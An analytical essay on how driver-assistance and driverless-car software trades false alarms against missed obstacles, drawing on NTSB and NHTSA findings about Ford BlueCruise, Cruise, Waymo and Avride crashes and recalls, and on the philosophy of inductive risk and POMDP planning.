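Three functions of the Mach-E could respond to an obstacle ahead: adaptive cruise control (ACC), forward collision warning and AEB. ACC, which is part of BlueCruise, holds the speed the driver sets and slows down for slower traffic. Forward collision warning sounds a chime and shows an alert.

The car combined its camera and radar readings into one estimate, with a confidence level from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking required a 5. The warning had no such threshold, and radar alone could trigger it for a moving object. Detection theory supports the stricter requirement for braking, because a needless emergency stop does more harm than a needless chime. But the levels are not probabilities, so nobody outside Ford can use them to calculate the implied weight of false alarms relative to missed detections.

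Requiring two sensors to agree makes a car miss more real obstacles, and how many more depends on the conditions. Suppose a camera finds 90 per cent of stopped cars by day and 40 per cent at night, while radar finds 95 per cent day or night. Suppose also the camera wrongly reports a stopped car at 1 per cent of harmless places and radar at 5 per cent, and that their errors are independent.

| The car brakes if a stopped car is reported by | Found by day | Found at night | False alarms |
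|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor | 99.5% | 97% | 6% |
| Radar alone | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Both sensors | 85.5% | 38% | 0.05% |

In an example with invented figures, requiring the radar and camera to agree cuts false alarms a hundredfold compared with radar alone. The rule also misses about 10 more stopped cars in every 100 by day and 57 more at night, because it can't detect a car that the camera misses. Ford's method of combining sensors is certainly subtler, but the NTSB describes the same weakness. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well but produces false detections of stationary ones, so manufacturers may delay or prevent emergency braking for a stopped vehicle that only the radar has detected.

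### Objects that have never moved

Radar has trouble telling a stopped car from a bridge support or an overhead sign, because all three approach at the speed of the car carrying the radar. An object that the radar has already detected moving is almost certainly a vehicle, so if it then stops, the car can brake for it with little risk of a false alarm. Software can therefore avoid many false alarms by responding only to objects that have been detected moving.

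Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control (ACC) did not slow for a detected stationary vehicle, which Ford defined as one that the sensors had never interpreted as moving. Below 65 mph, it could slow for one if the sensors classified it as a hazard. Ford told the NTSB that it was concerned about mistaking signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped vehicles, and about the effect of sudden phantom deceleration on surrounding traffic. A faster car must decide from further away, where the sensors are more likely to pick out the wrong object. Ford also said its approach was consistent with the rest of the industry. The owner's manual warned that ACC was not a collision avoidance system, but it did not specifically say that ACC would not slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

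The rule seems to conflict with the threshold formula. A false alarm from ACC should do less harm than one from AEB because ACC brakes more gently, so ACC ought to act on weaker evidence. If a car doing 70 mph slows at 3 metres per second squared for one second and then holds its new speed, a driver following one second (about 31 metres) behind would take about ten seconds to close the gap, even without reacting. Yet above 65 mph Ford's ACC could not slow for a car it had never detected moving, however strong the evidence, whereas AEB could still brake for one at the highest confidence level. The most likely defence is that highways have so many signs and bridges that even a low false-alarm rate at each could make ACC slow needlessly on most journeys.

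Most vehicles on a highway are moving or have recently moved, so the rule rarely matters. The exceptions include a broken-down car, the car of someone who has stopped to help, and the back of a queue that has already stopped. The rule puts extra risk on the people in and around those vehicles and on the occupants of the car that may hit them. It benefits the BlueCruise user, who gets a smoother journey, and the drivers behind.

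### San Antonio and Philadelphia

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E doing 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had already changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford driver had been looking at the central screen for directions to a charging station. BlueCruise alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. It issued these alerts only after a driver had looked away continuously for at least five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer.

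The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and attributed it to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. It listed the Honda's position and the inability of Ford's system, including AEB, to detect and respond to the Honda as contributing factors. The Honda's driver probably had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the legal standard for intoxication, which may have been why he stopped there.

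Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a Mach-E going 72 mph in a 45 mph roadworks zone hit a Hyundai Elantra in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Elantra's driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota Prius to help and was getting out. The Prius driver was standing near the Elantra, and both men died. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre; the legal limit is 0.08. She was probably also using a phone, which she held in line with the road, so the monitoring camera classed her as attentive.

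The probable cause of this crash was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction from overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. The NTSB listed her speed as a contributing factor and criticised Ford for poorly integrating its speed-limit function with BlueCruise, which allowed excessive speed in a work zone. The NTSB did not name the 65 mph rule or the AEB confidence requirement as a cause of either crash, although the "inability to detect and respond" it cited in San Antonio includes any part they played there.

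### Whether other settings would have helped

According to the Philadelphia car's recorder, the combined camera and radar estimate showed no vehicle ahead between 1.6 and 0.6 seconds before impact. At 0.4 seconds, it showed the Elantra about 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0. Even if Ford had let AEB act at level 0, braking at 1 g from that moment would have cut the impact speed by only 7 to 9 mph, depending on how quickly the brakes built up force. A lower confidence threshold at that stage would therefore not have saved either man.

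An earlier filter, which discards radar echoes classified as signs or bridges, might have mattered more. The recorder stored the system's estimate of the vehicle ahead, not the raw echoes, so its data can't show whether the radar had detected the Elantra sooner and the software had discarded the echo. A camera image from one second before impact appears to show a person beside the Elantra. Ford's pedestrian detection had its own speed limit of 50 mph, so at 72 mph the car would not have braked for the Prius driver as a pedestrian, however clearly the camera captured him.

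In San Antonio the equivalent recorder saved nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power, so nobody knows whether the car detected the Honda. If it did, the 65 mph rule could have made the crash more severe. By a rough calculation, if ACC had begun slowing at 3 metres per second squared about 135 metres from the Honda, the impact speed would have been about 39 mph. The NTSB cites crash data in which the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76 per cent at 74 mph and less than 1 per cent at 39 mph.

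That calculation assumes the car can recognise a stopped vehicle at 135 metres in the dark. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current camera and radar systems to detect a stationary target with enough confidence to brake in such conditions. If Ford is right, its rule is defensible under the theory set out earlier, in which the best policy for a nearly useless detector may be almost never to brake.

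A manufacturer with a poor detector can also limit the system's speed instead of accepting more missed cars or more phantom braking. Ford allowed drivers to use BlueCruise hands-free up to 80 mph and with hands on the wheel up to 113 mph. It could have capped BlueCruise at 65 mph, a speed at which ACC still responded to stationary vehicles, but this would have made its customers' journeys slower. The NTSB recommended that federal guidelines set maximum speeds for such systems based on their capabilities. It also concluded that the warning and AEB would have been more likely to help in Philadelphia if the car had been traveling at 45 mph.

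Making BlueCruise slower would probably do little harm to safety. Cicchino (2024), whom the NTSB cites, found that cars from two manufacturers with Level 2 systems did not have lower crash rates than the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features. If that holds for BlueCruise, the main benefit of its higher speeds is convenience, which must be weighed against the extra risk to people in stopped vehicles. However, drivers may respond to a slower system by driving manually and speeding.

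### The harm that phantom braking does

Ford's concern about needless braking is well founded. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation of about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. Owners said their cars slowed suddenly on highways while driver assistance was on, often several times in one journey. NHTSA had no reports of resulting crashes or injuries at that point. In the same month it opened an investigation of about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints that AEB had activated with nothing in the way. Six complaints alleged a collision with minor injuries. NHTSA widened the Honda investigation to nearly 3 million vehicles in 2024.

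These numbers amount to roughly one complaint for every 1,200 Teslas and one for every 6,100 Hondas. They are a poor measure of how often phantom braking happens, since many drivers never complain and some who do may have overlooked a real hazard. They are also of little use for judging how much harm it causes. More direct evidence of harm comes from Zoox, a driverless-taxi company owned by Amazon. In 2024 two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox test vehicles that had braked suddenly, and both suffered minor injuries. In 2025 Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles to reduce unexpected hard braking.

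Braking on a false alarm can endanger people behind the car, who may be as poorly protected as motorcyclists. The tradeoff between false alarms and misses is therefore not always between a customer's convenience and a stranger's safety.

False alarms can also cause misses if they lead drivers to switch the system off. Suppose a sensitive AEB catches 95 per cent of hazards but one driver in ten disables it, while a less sensitive version catches 90 per cent and only one driver in 50 disables it. Across all drivers, the sensitive version catches 85.5 per cent of hazards and the other catches 88.2 per cent. The effect depends on how many drivers disable AEB because of false alarms, which complaint counts do not measure. Ford let drivers disable AEB, even while using BlueCruise, but it came back on each time the car started. Neither driver in the two crashes had disabled it. The NTSB still counted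 the option as a deficiency and recommended that BlueCruise in new Fords require AEB to be on.

### A safety standard that tests for both errors

No US safety standard set minimum performance for AEB when Ford built these cars. The Mach-E did well in voluntary tests, but at much lower speeds. The US government's rating programme tested AEB against a stopped car at up to 25 mph, and its European counterpart, Euro NCAP, at up to about 50 mph. A car could therefore earn good ratings without braking for stationary vehicles at highway speed. Euro NCAP has since added tests of ACC in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 81 mph.

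In May 2024 NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires AEB on all new light vehicles. The NTSB summarises its main demands:

- at up to 62 mph, the car must completely avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, even a stationary one
- between 62 and 90 mph, AEB must activate, but the standard does not specify by how much it must reduce the speed
- at up to 45 mph, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian

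The requirements also apply at night. Both Fords were in the middle speed band, where a car could comply by braking too late to make much difference. The NTSB considers a case where the car brakes earlier. At 62 mph, a car needs to start braking at least 146 feet (about 45 metres) from a stopped vehicle to avoid hitting it. If the same car were travelling at 74 mph and started braking at that distance, it would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph.

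FMVSS 127 tests for false alarms in two scenes. The car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate like those used to cover holes in the road in one, and between two parked cars in the other. AEB must not add more than 0.25 g of braking in either. These tests would catch a system that brakes at almost any strong radar echo, but they can't show how often a car brakes needlessly in ordinary use. Even 20 runs over the plate without a false alarm would be statistically compatible with a rate of one false alarm per seven plates. Neither scene includes the overhead signs and bridges that Ford gave as reasons for its 65 mph rule.

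A manufacturer can therefore pass with a wide range of trade-offs between missed detections and false alarms, as long as its cars brake for the test targets at particular speeds and don't brake for the plate or the parked cars. The standard leaves most of the false-alarm rate to the manufacturer, who has commercial reasons to keep it low.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. NHTSA made small corrections in November 2024 and denied the other changes that petitioners had requested (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the litigation and a regulatory freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what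 form the standard would take effect.

On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is formally published, although NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents the change as an extension. The agency justifies the delay by saying that AEB technology has progressed less than it expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light.

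Those test results are evidence of misses. NHTSA is asking for data about false alarms and the risks of unexpected braking, so it has proposed the delay before gathering evidence of how much phantom braking the present standard would cause. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay", as Perez reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026).

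New cars would still have AEB during the delay. Twenty manufacturers now fit it to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States, under a voluntary commitment described in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. But for two more years, manufacturers could still decide for themselves how well it must work at night and at highway speed.

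### How safety engineers count the driver

Manufacturers usually assess such choices with two international standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the sensors or software are not good enough, or when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. Some suggest that, in this practice, manufacturers treat unwanted braking more strictly than missed braking because they presume that a driver will respond if the system fails to brake.

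Neither standard ranks the two errors. ISO 26262 instead has engineers grade each hazardous event for severity (1 to 3), for exposure, meaning how common the situation is (1 to 4), and for controllability, meaning how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm (1 to 3). The grades combine in a table that is equivalent to adding them up. A total of 10 gives the strictest rating, D. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. The following grades for AEB failures on a highway are illustrative:

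| Failure | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes hard for nothing, with a car close behind | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Fails to brake for a stopped car, attentive driver | 3 | 2 | 1 | Ordinary quality management |
| Fails to brake for a stopped car, inattentive driver | 3 | 2 | 3 | B |

Unwanted braking gets the strictest treatment under these grades, but the presumed driver explains only half the gap. The other half comes from exposure, since a car often has traffic close behind it and seldom meets a stopped car in its lane. Engineers could defend different numbers, for example by giving unwanted braking a lower severity if the system limited how hard and how long it could brake, or by treating the driver behind as better able to respond.

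The method can produce the suspected asymmetry, but that doesn't mean manufacturers generally use it that way, and they seldom publish their ratings. Ford gave the NTSB reasons based on sensor limits and surrounding traffic, not on a rating under either standard. ISO 26262 may not apply to a miss like the one in Philadelphia, because a camera can overlook a stopped vehicle at night without any malfunction in the car. That kind of miss falls under ISO 21448, which classes a driver looking at a phone as foreseeable misuse.

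BlueCruise gives reason to doubt the controllability grade. An engineer who assigns the lowest grade, 1, assumes that at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm. That may be reasonable if the driver is steering and watching the road when AEB fails, but it is much harder to defend if the car has been steering itself. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), also cited by the NTSB, surveyed owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. Between 12 and 52 per cent, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating the system as fully self-driving. Their comfort doesn't show that they would fail to brake, but an engineer who carried the grade over from a manually driven car to one with BlueCruise would be relying on a driver whom BlueCruise had made less attentive.

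## Acting on a mistaken picture of the scene

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so its software needs rules for what to do when part of the system fails, when it can't interpret the road scene, or when the car has just hit something.

The industry's usual answer is to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The safety engineer Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk in that state need not be minimal. A car can stop where it is, pull over first, carry on, or wait while a remote worker looks at the scene. If the software has misread the scene, each of these defaults endangers different people.

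| Default | Who is at risk if the software is wrong |
|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | People in vehicles coming up behind, and anyone waiting for an ambulance that the car blocks |
| Pull over | Anyone under the car, beside it or on the way to the kerb |
| Carry on | Whoever the software has overlooked ahead |
| Stop and ask a remote worker | The same people as for stopping, and then whoever the worker overlooks |

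Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, used several of these. Under its rules for malfunctions, a car with a minor fault finished its shift, one with a more serious fault pulled over, and one that had lost its main driving functions stopped quickly in its lane. Cruise had separate rules for after a collision.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car with no passengers and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. The engineering consultancy Exponent later reconstructed what happened from the Cruise car's data. Its analysis, with many passages blacked out, is an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

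When the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction. On the far side, a woman began to cross against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, with oncoming traffic in front of her.

| Seconds before (−) or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk. The software has been tracking her for 30 seconds |
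| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's now suggest a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking |
| −2.0 to −0.3 | The software tracks and classifies her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
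| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

The software had correctly predicted the paths of the woman and the Nissan, but it checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they might hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the software could no longer track her steadily, and the car finally braked for "occupied space" without having identified a person there. In Tempe, too, the software had failed to use what it had already recorded about a pedestrian.

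Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if it had started braking by the moment she landed in its lane. A human driver would probably have hit her too. Drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping from that speed takes another 1.1 seconds or more. Even a driver who reacted to the Nissan's impact would not have stopped in time.

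Koopman focuses on the car's earlier behavior. It accelerated the whole time the woman was in its lane because its prediction model indicated that she would be gone when it arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers to slow down or take other action as necessary for the safety of someone in a crosswalk. The prediction was correct, as most such predictions presumably are, but a car that speeds up because of one has less time to respond if the person turns back or another vehicle throws her into its path. Accelerating gets the people in the car to their destination slightly sooner by putting the pedestrian at greater risk.

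### A frontal impact recorded as a side collision

Cruise's software registered a collision when combined sensor data exceeded a threshold that varied with the situation. It then graded the severity, partly by what the car had hit and partly by which side of the car had hit it. The grading by object was cautious because the software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a *vulnerable road user*, meaning a person outside a vehicle, even if it had no label for the object. Losing the woman's label therefore did not affect what the car did after hitting her.

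The second part failed. The software estimated the point of impact from the tracked positions of nearby objects just before the collision. By then she was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar sensors could see only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software recorded an impact on the car's side, although the front bumper had hit her. It graded side collisions as less severe, so it ordered an "outermost lane stop", Cruise's term for pulling over, instead of the emergency stop it would have ordered for a frontal collision with a person.

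The car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not count the position as a place to stop, and the car drove on at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Koopman, citing the Quinn Emanuel report, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

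The wrong point of impact and the wrong map label were defects, since neither had any advantage, but the rule that connected them to the pullover was a choice. It let a car drive away from a collision with a presumed person, a twentieth of a second after stopping, without establishing where that person was. Under the threshold formula, if dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should move only when the probability that someone is underneath is below about 0.1 per cent. The probability is far higher than that when a car has just hit a presumed person and can no longer detect them.

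Asking for help would have taken little time. Cruise's remote workers in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. One recalled that it was "already pulling over to the side" by then, and another had seen the woman flung onto the bonnet and heard the bumps. If the car had waited about three seconds longer, someone would have been connected before it moved, although the video was slightly delayed and a worker needs time to understand it. Koopman thinks a short wait for remote assistance is justified after any detected collision, regardless of public pressure to keep roads clear.

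### The case for pulling over

That pressure had a reasonable basis. Cruise cars had repeatedly stopped in San Francisco's streets, blocking traffic and getting in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suggests that criticism of these strandings may have influenced the design. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA (2026) told driverless-car developers that their technology must "get out of the way". The letter described cars that blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters or drove directly into emergency scenes.

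Stopped vehicles also cause crashes. The two men killed in Philadelphia were beside cars that had stopped in a highway lane. After a scrape with another car on a fast road, pulling over is probably the safest response for a driverless car. The case for pulling over is much weaker on a 25 mph street when the car has hit something smaller than a vehicle, because following drivers have more time to stop and a person on the ground may be too close for the sensors to detect.

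The harm from blocking a road is easy to undercount because crash reports include a person dragged by a car but not a patient whose ambulance arrives four minutes late. A company that tuned its fallback rules on crash data alone would therefore tend to make its cars stop too readily.

The order of events was different in Santa Monica, California, where a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked, hit a schoolchild and stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, a remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries and had walked to the kerb unaided, so the scene was far easier to understand than the one in San Francisco.

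### What Cruise changed

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023; NHTSA no. 23E-086) covers the collision software in 950 vehicles. It describes the fault narrowly, as pulling over when the car should have stayed put, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. Cruise updated the software and stated that the new version would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The report does not estimate how much more often the update would keep cars in a live traffic lane when they could safely have moved.

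Cruise estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles, so a company could easily test over that distance without seeing such a collision. At the same rate, Waymo's 170 million driverless miles through the end of 2025 would have included between two and 17 of them.

NHTSA's investigation began with the broader question of whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. The *ODI Resume* (2025) that closed the investigation lists 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians and five collisions, three of them with injuries. In all five, the car took evasive action. NHTSA closed the case because of the recall and because Cruise had stopped operating. It never ruled on whether a car should accelerate towards someone who is still in its lane.

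By then Cruise had also recalled its software for the opposite error. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* states that Cruise's cars could brake unexpectedly when another road user followed closely, which raised the risk of a rear-end collision.

### Getting out of a school bus's way

Waymo's cars also moved when they should have stayed still, although they had not hit anything. Texas drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus showing its stop signals while children get on or off. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that some of its cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

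Waymo had designed the cars to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car on. This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem, which began with a release dated 20 August 2025. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, which upset the balance between the rule to wait for school buses and the rule to avoid impeding priority vehicles.

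Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo updated its cars so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. This ranking is unusually explicit, although it ranks manoeuvres, not people. The new ranking delays passengers when a bus really is waiting for the car to move, but the old one exposed children crossing the road to a passing car when the software wrongly concluded that the bus was waiting.

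The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions linked to the fault. Before the filing, Topka, who heads defect investigations at NHTSA, had written to Waymo about 19 documented incidents in Austin, Texas, and asked whether the company planned a recall.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

On the morning of 12 January 2026, after the update, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

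In this kind of remote assistance, workers supply information or advice while the software continues to drive, so the software needs a rule for how much weight to give their answers. As an invented example, suppose the software had put the probability of an active school bus at 60 per cent, and that workers give the wrong answer one time in 20. After a "No", the probability would still be about 7 per cent. Driving on would then make sense only if passing an active bus were less than about 13 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. One answer may therefore be too little evidence when a mistake could kill a child. The car could have asked a second worker or waited for the bus to leave.

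Five human drivers passed the same bus, so the worker's mistake didn't make the Waymo car behave worse than the traffic around it. But the software had correctly stopped the car, and the exchange with the worker undid that protection. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The rate of incidents per school day could still have fallen, because the fault had been on the road for only about two months before the update and NHTSA's count may cover a much longer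 period afterwards. The 12 January incident also had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. Waymo may have fixed the ranking while its cars went on passing buses for other reasons. NHTSA now intends to establish whether that happened.

Waymo has since described another fault as a matter of priorities. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (Waymo, 2026) says that the company's cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they failed to recognise the zone or were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 30 November 2026) reported recalls of all 4,488 Waymo vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

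### "Inappropriate assertiveness"

In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, whose automated cars carry passengers for Uber in Dallas with a human operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) cites 16 crashes, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. Videos showed cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for vehicles ahead and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA wrote that this "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", whereas regulators usually describe a defect as something that a vehicle fails to do.

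A car that doesn't detect the vehicle beside it is incompetent, while one that detects it, estimates a 3 per cent chance of contact and changes lanes anyway is assertive. Whether 3 per cent is too high depends on how one weighs a collision against a delay. An assertive car saves its passengers time by making other drivers brake or give way. NHTSA treated a company's choice about caution as a possible safety defect when it named assertiveness, but it has made no finding on this.

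The crashes probably involved both failings. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), filed in August for 223 vehicles, gives the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". That describes a calibration error, because the software's confidence that a manoeuvre was safe was too high. Avride's remedy, however, made the cars more cautious by restricting their sideways movements and stopping them from changing lanes when the software identified a potential conflict.

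Avride acknowledged that the cars could swerve or merge too suddenly for an operator to prevent a collision. It had finished installing the main updates on 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its investigation, and presented the recall as a report of a problem already solved. Neither Avride nor NHTSA stated how large a gap a car should leave before changing lanes, or what chance of contact would be acceptable, so another developer cannot tell from the case how assertive its own cars may be.

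## Uncertainty in world models, and whether reporting it removes the value judgment

Avride's cars changed lanes too confidently. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 discards any detection that scores 0.45. An engineer could reply that these are design faults and that a better design would not need such settings.

A better design would have perception assign a probability to everything that might be there and pass all of it to the planner, which weighs how bad each outcome would be and decides what to do. The car's *world model*, its internal picture of its surroundings and what will happen next, would contain only facts and degrees of belief. The value judgments would all be in the planner, where people could find and debate them. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether scientists can divide their work this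 way, assigning probabilities and leaving the value judgments to others.

### Accepting a hypothesis, or only giving its probability

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must judge whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would require much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded, before the first atomic explosion, for the hypothesis that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. A detector that outputs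 either "pedestrian" or nothing is subject to this risk many times a second.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting hypotheses requires value judgments and concluded that scientists should not accept any. Suppose a test shows that a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough to inoculate a pet monkey but too low to inoculate a child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis gives the vet and the doctor the same verdict. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for the monkey. Jeffrey therefore argued that the scientist should report the probability and let the vet and the doctor each decide.

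Jeffrey's argument applies well to cars. A car may use one estimate of an obstacle for a warning chime, gentle slowing and emergency braking. Ford, for example, required stronger evidence for emergency braking than for the chime. If perception applies a single threshold before any of these functions receives the estimate, that threshold can be right for at most one of them.

Rudner had anticipated the reply, and wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, so accepting that hypothesis requires a value judgment too. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that these difficulties "may be fatal".

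Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. A person can have a degree of belief without deciding to, but giving someone else a figure is an act with consequences. Perception software resembles the adviser because its engineers decide which figures it passes on and in what form. How much this matters depends on how far those figures can be from the truth and whether the errors would change what the car does.

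### Slowing for a 10 per cent chance of a pedestrian

The engineering version of Jeffrey's proposal is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the belief-based model that Roff expected driving software to resemble. As *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (2017) defines it, a POMDP includes a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state, and an observation model, which gives the probability of each reading. After taking action *a* and receiving observation *o*, the software uses both, with Bayes' rule, to turn its old belief *b* about the state *s* into a new belief *b′* about the next state *s′*:

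$$b'(s') \;\propto\; P(o\mid s',a)\sum_{s} P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The sum predicts where things will be after the action. The factor in front then raises the probability of states that make the new reading likely and lowers the probability of the others.

Suppose a car is approaching a parked van, and its world model assigns a 10 per cent probability to a pedestrian being about to step out from behind the van. The software can carry on, brake hard, or slow a little and take another reading half a second later, when the car can still stop. The penalties, invented for this example, are 1,000 for hitting her at full speed, 300 for hitting her at the reduced speed, 10 for braking hard and 2 for slowing. The new reading will detect her 90 per cent of the time if she is there, and will falsely detect somebody 5 per cent of the time if nobody is.

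| Action | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.1 × 1,000 | 100 |
| Brake hard now | 10 | 10 |
| Slow and look again | 2 + 0.135 × 10 + 0.01 × 300 | 6.35 |

Slowing always incurs a loss of 2. There is then a 13.5 per cent chance that the new reading indicates a pedestrian, which raises the estimated probability that she is there to 67 per cent and makes the car brake. There is also a 1 per cent chance that she is there and the sensor fails to detect her. Slowing has the lowest expected loss, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 would continue as if nobody were there.

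Given the same losses, the car should carry on if the probability is below about 0.26 per cent, brake hard if it is above about 19.5 per cent, and slow if it is in between. Jeffrey remarked that a skater who trusts thin ice "cannot arrange to fall in only part way", but a car can commit itself partly by slowing. It also gains information as it slows, and together these are a large advantage over any rule that turns evidence into a yes or a no.

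The separation between facts and values also works here as its defenders intended. Someone who thought collisions were only a tenth as bad would start slowing at 2.8 per cent instead of 0.26 per cent, but would have no reason to change the belief.

### What the planner leaves out to save time

The example has only one possible pedestrian and one further reading, but 20 objects that might each do one of two things give over a million combinations. Planners usually search a tree of possible futures, in which each belief branches once for every combination of an action and a reading that could follow it. Three actions and two readings give six branches per step, or about 60 million after ten steps. A car has a fraction of a second to search them, so every practical planner leaves some possibilities out.

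*PORCA* (2018), a planner for driving among many pedestrians, reduces computation by splitting planning into two levels. A conventional search first chooses the path, and the POMDP then controls only the car's speed along it. Uncertainty about where a pedestrian wants to go can therefore lead the POMDP to slow the car, but not to steer around her.

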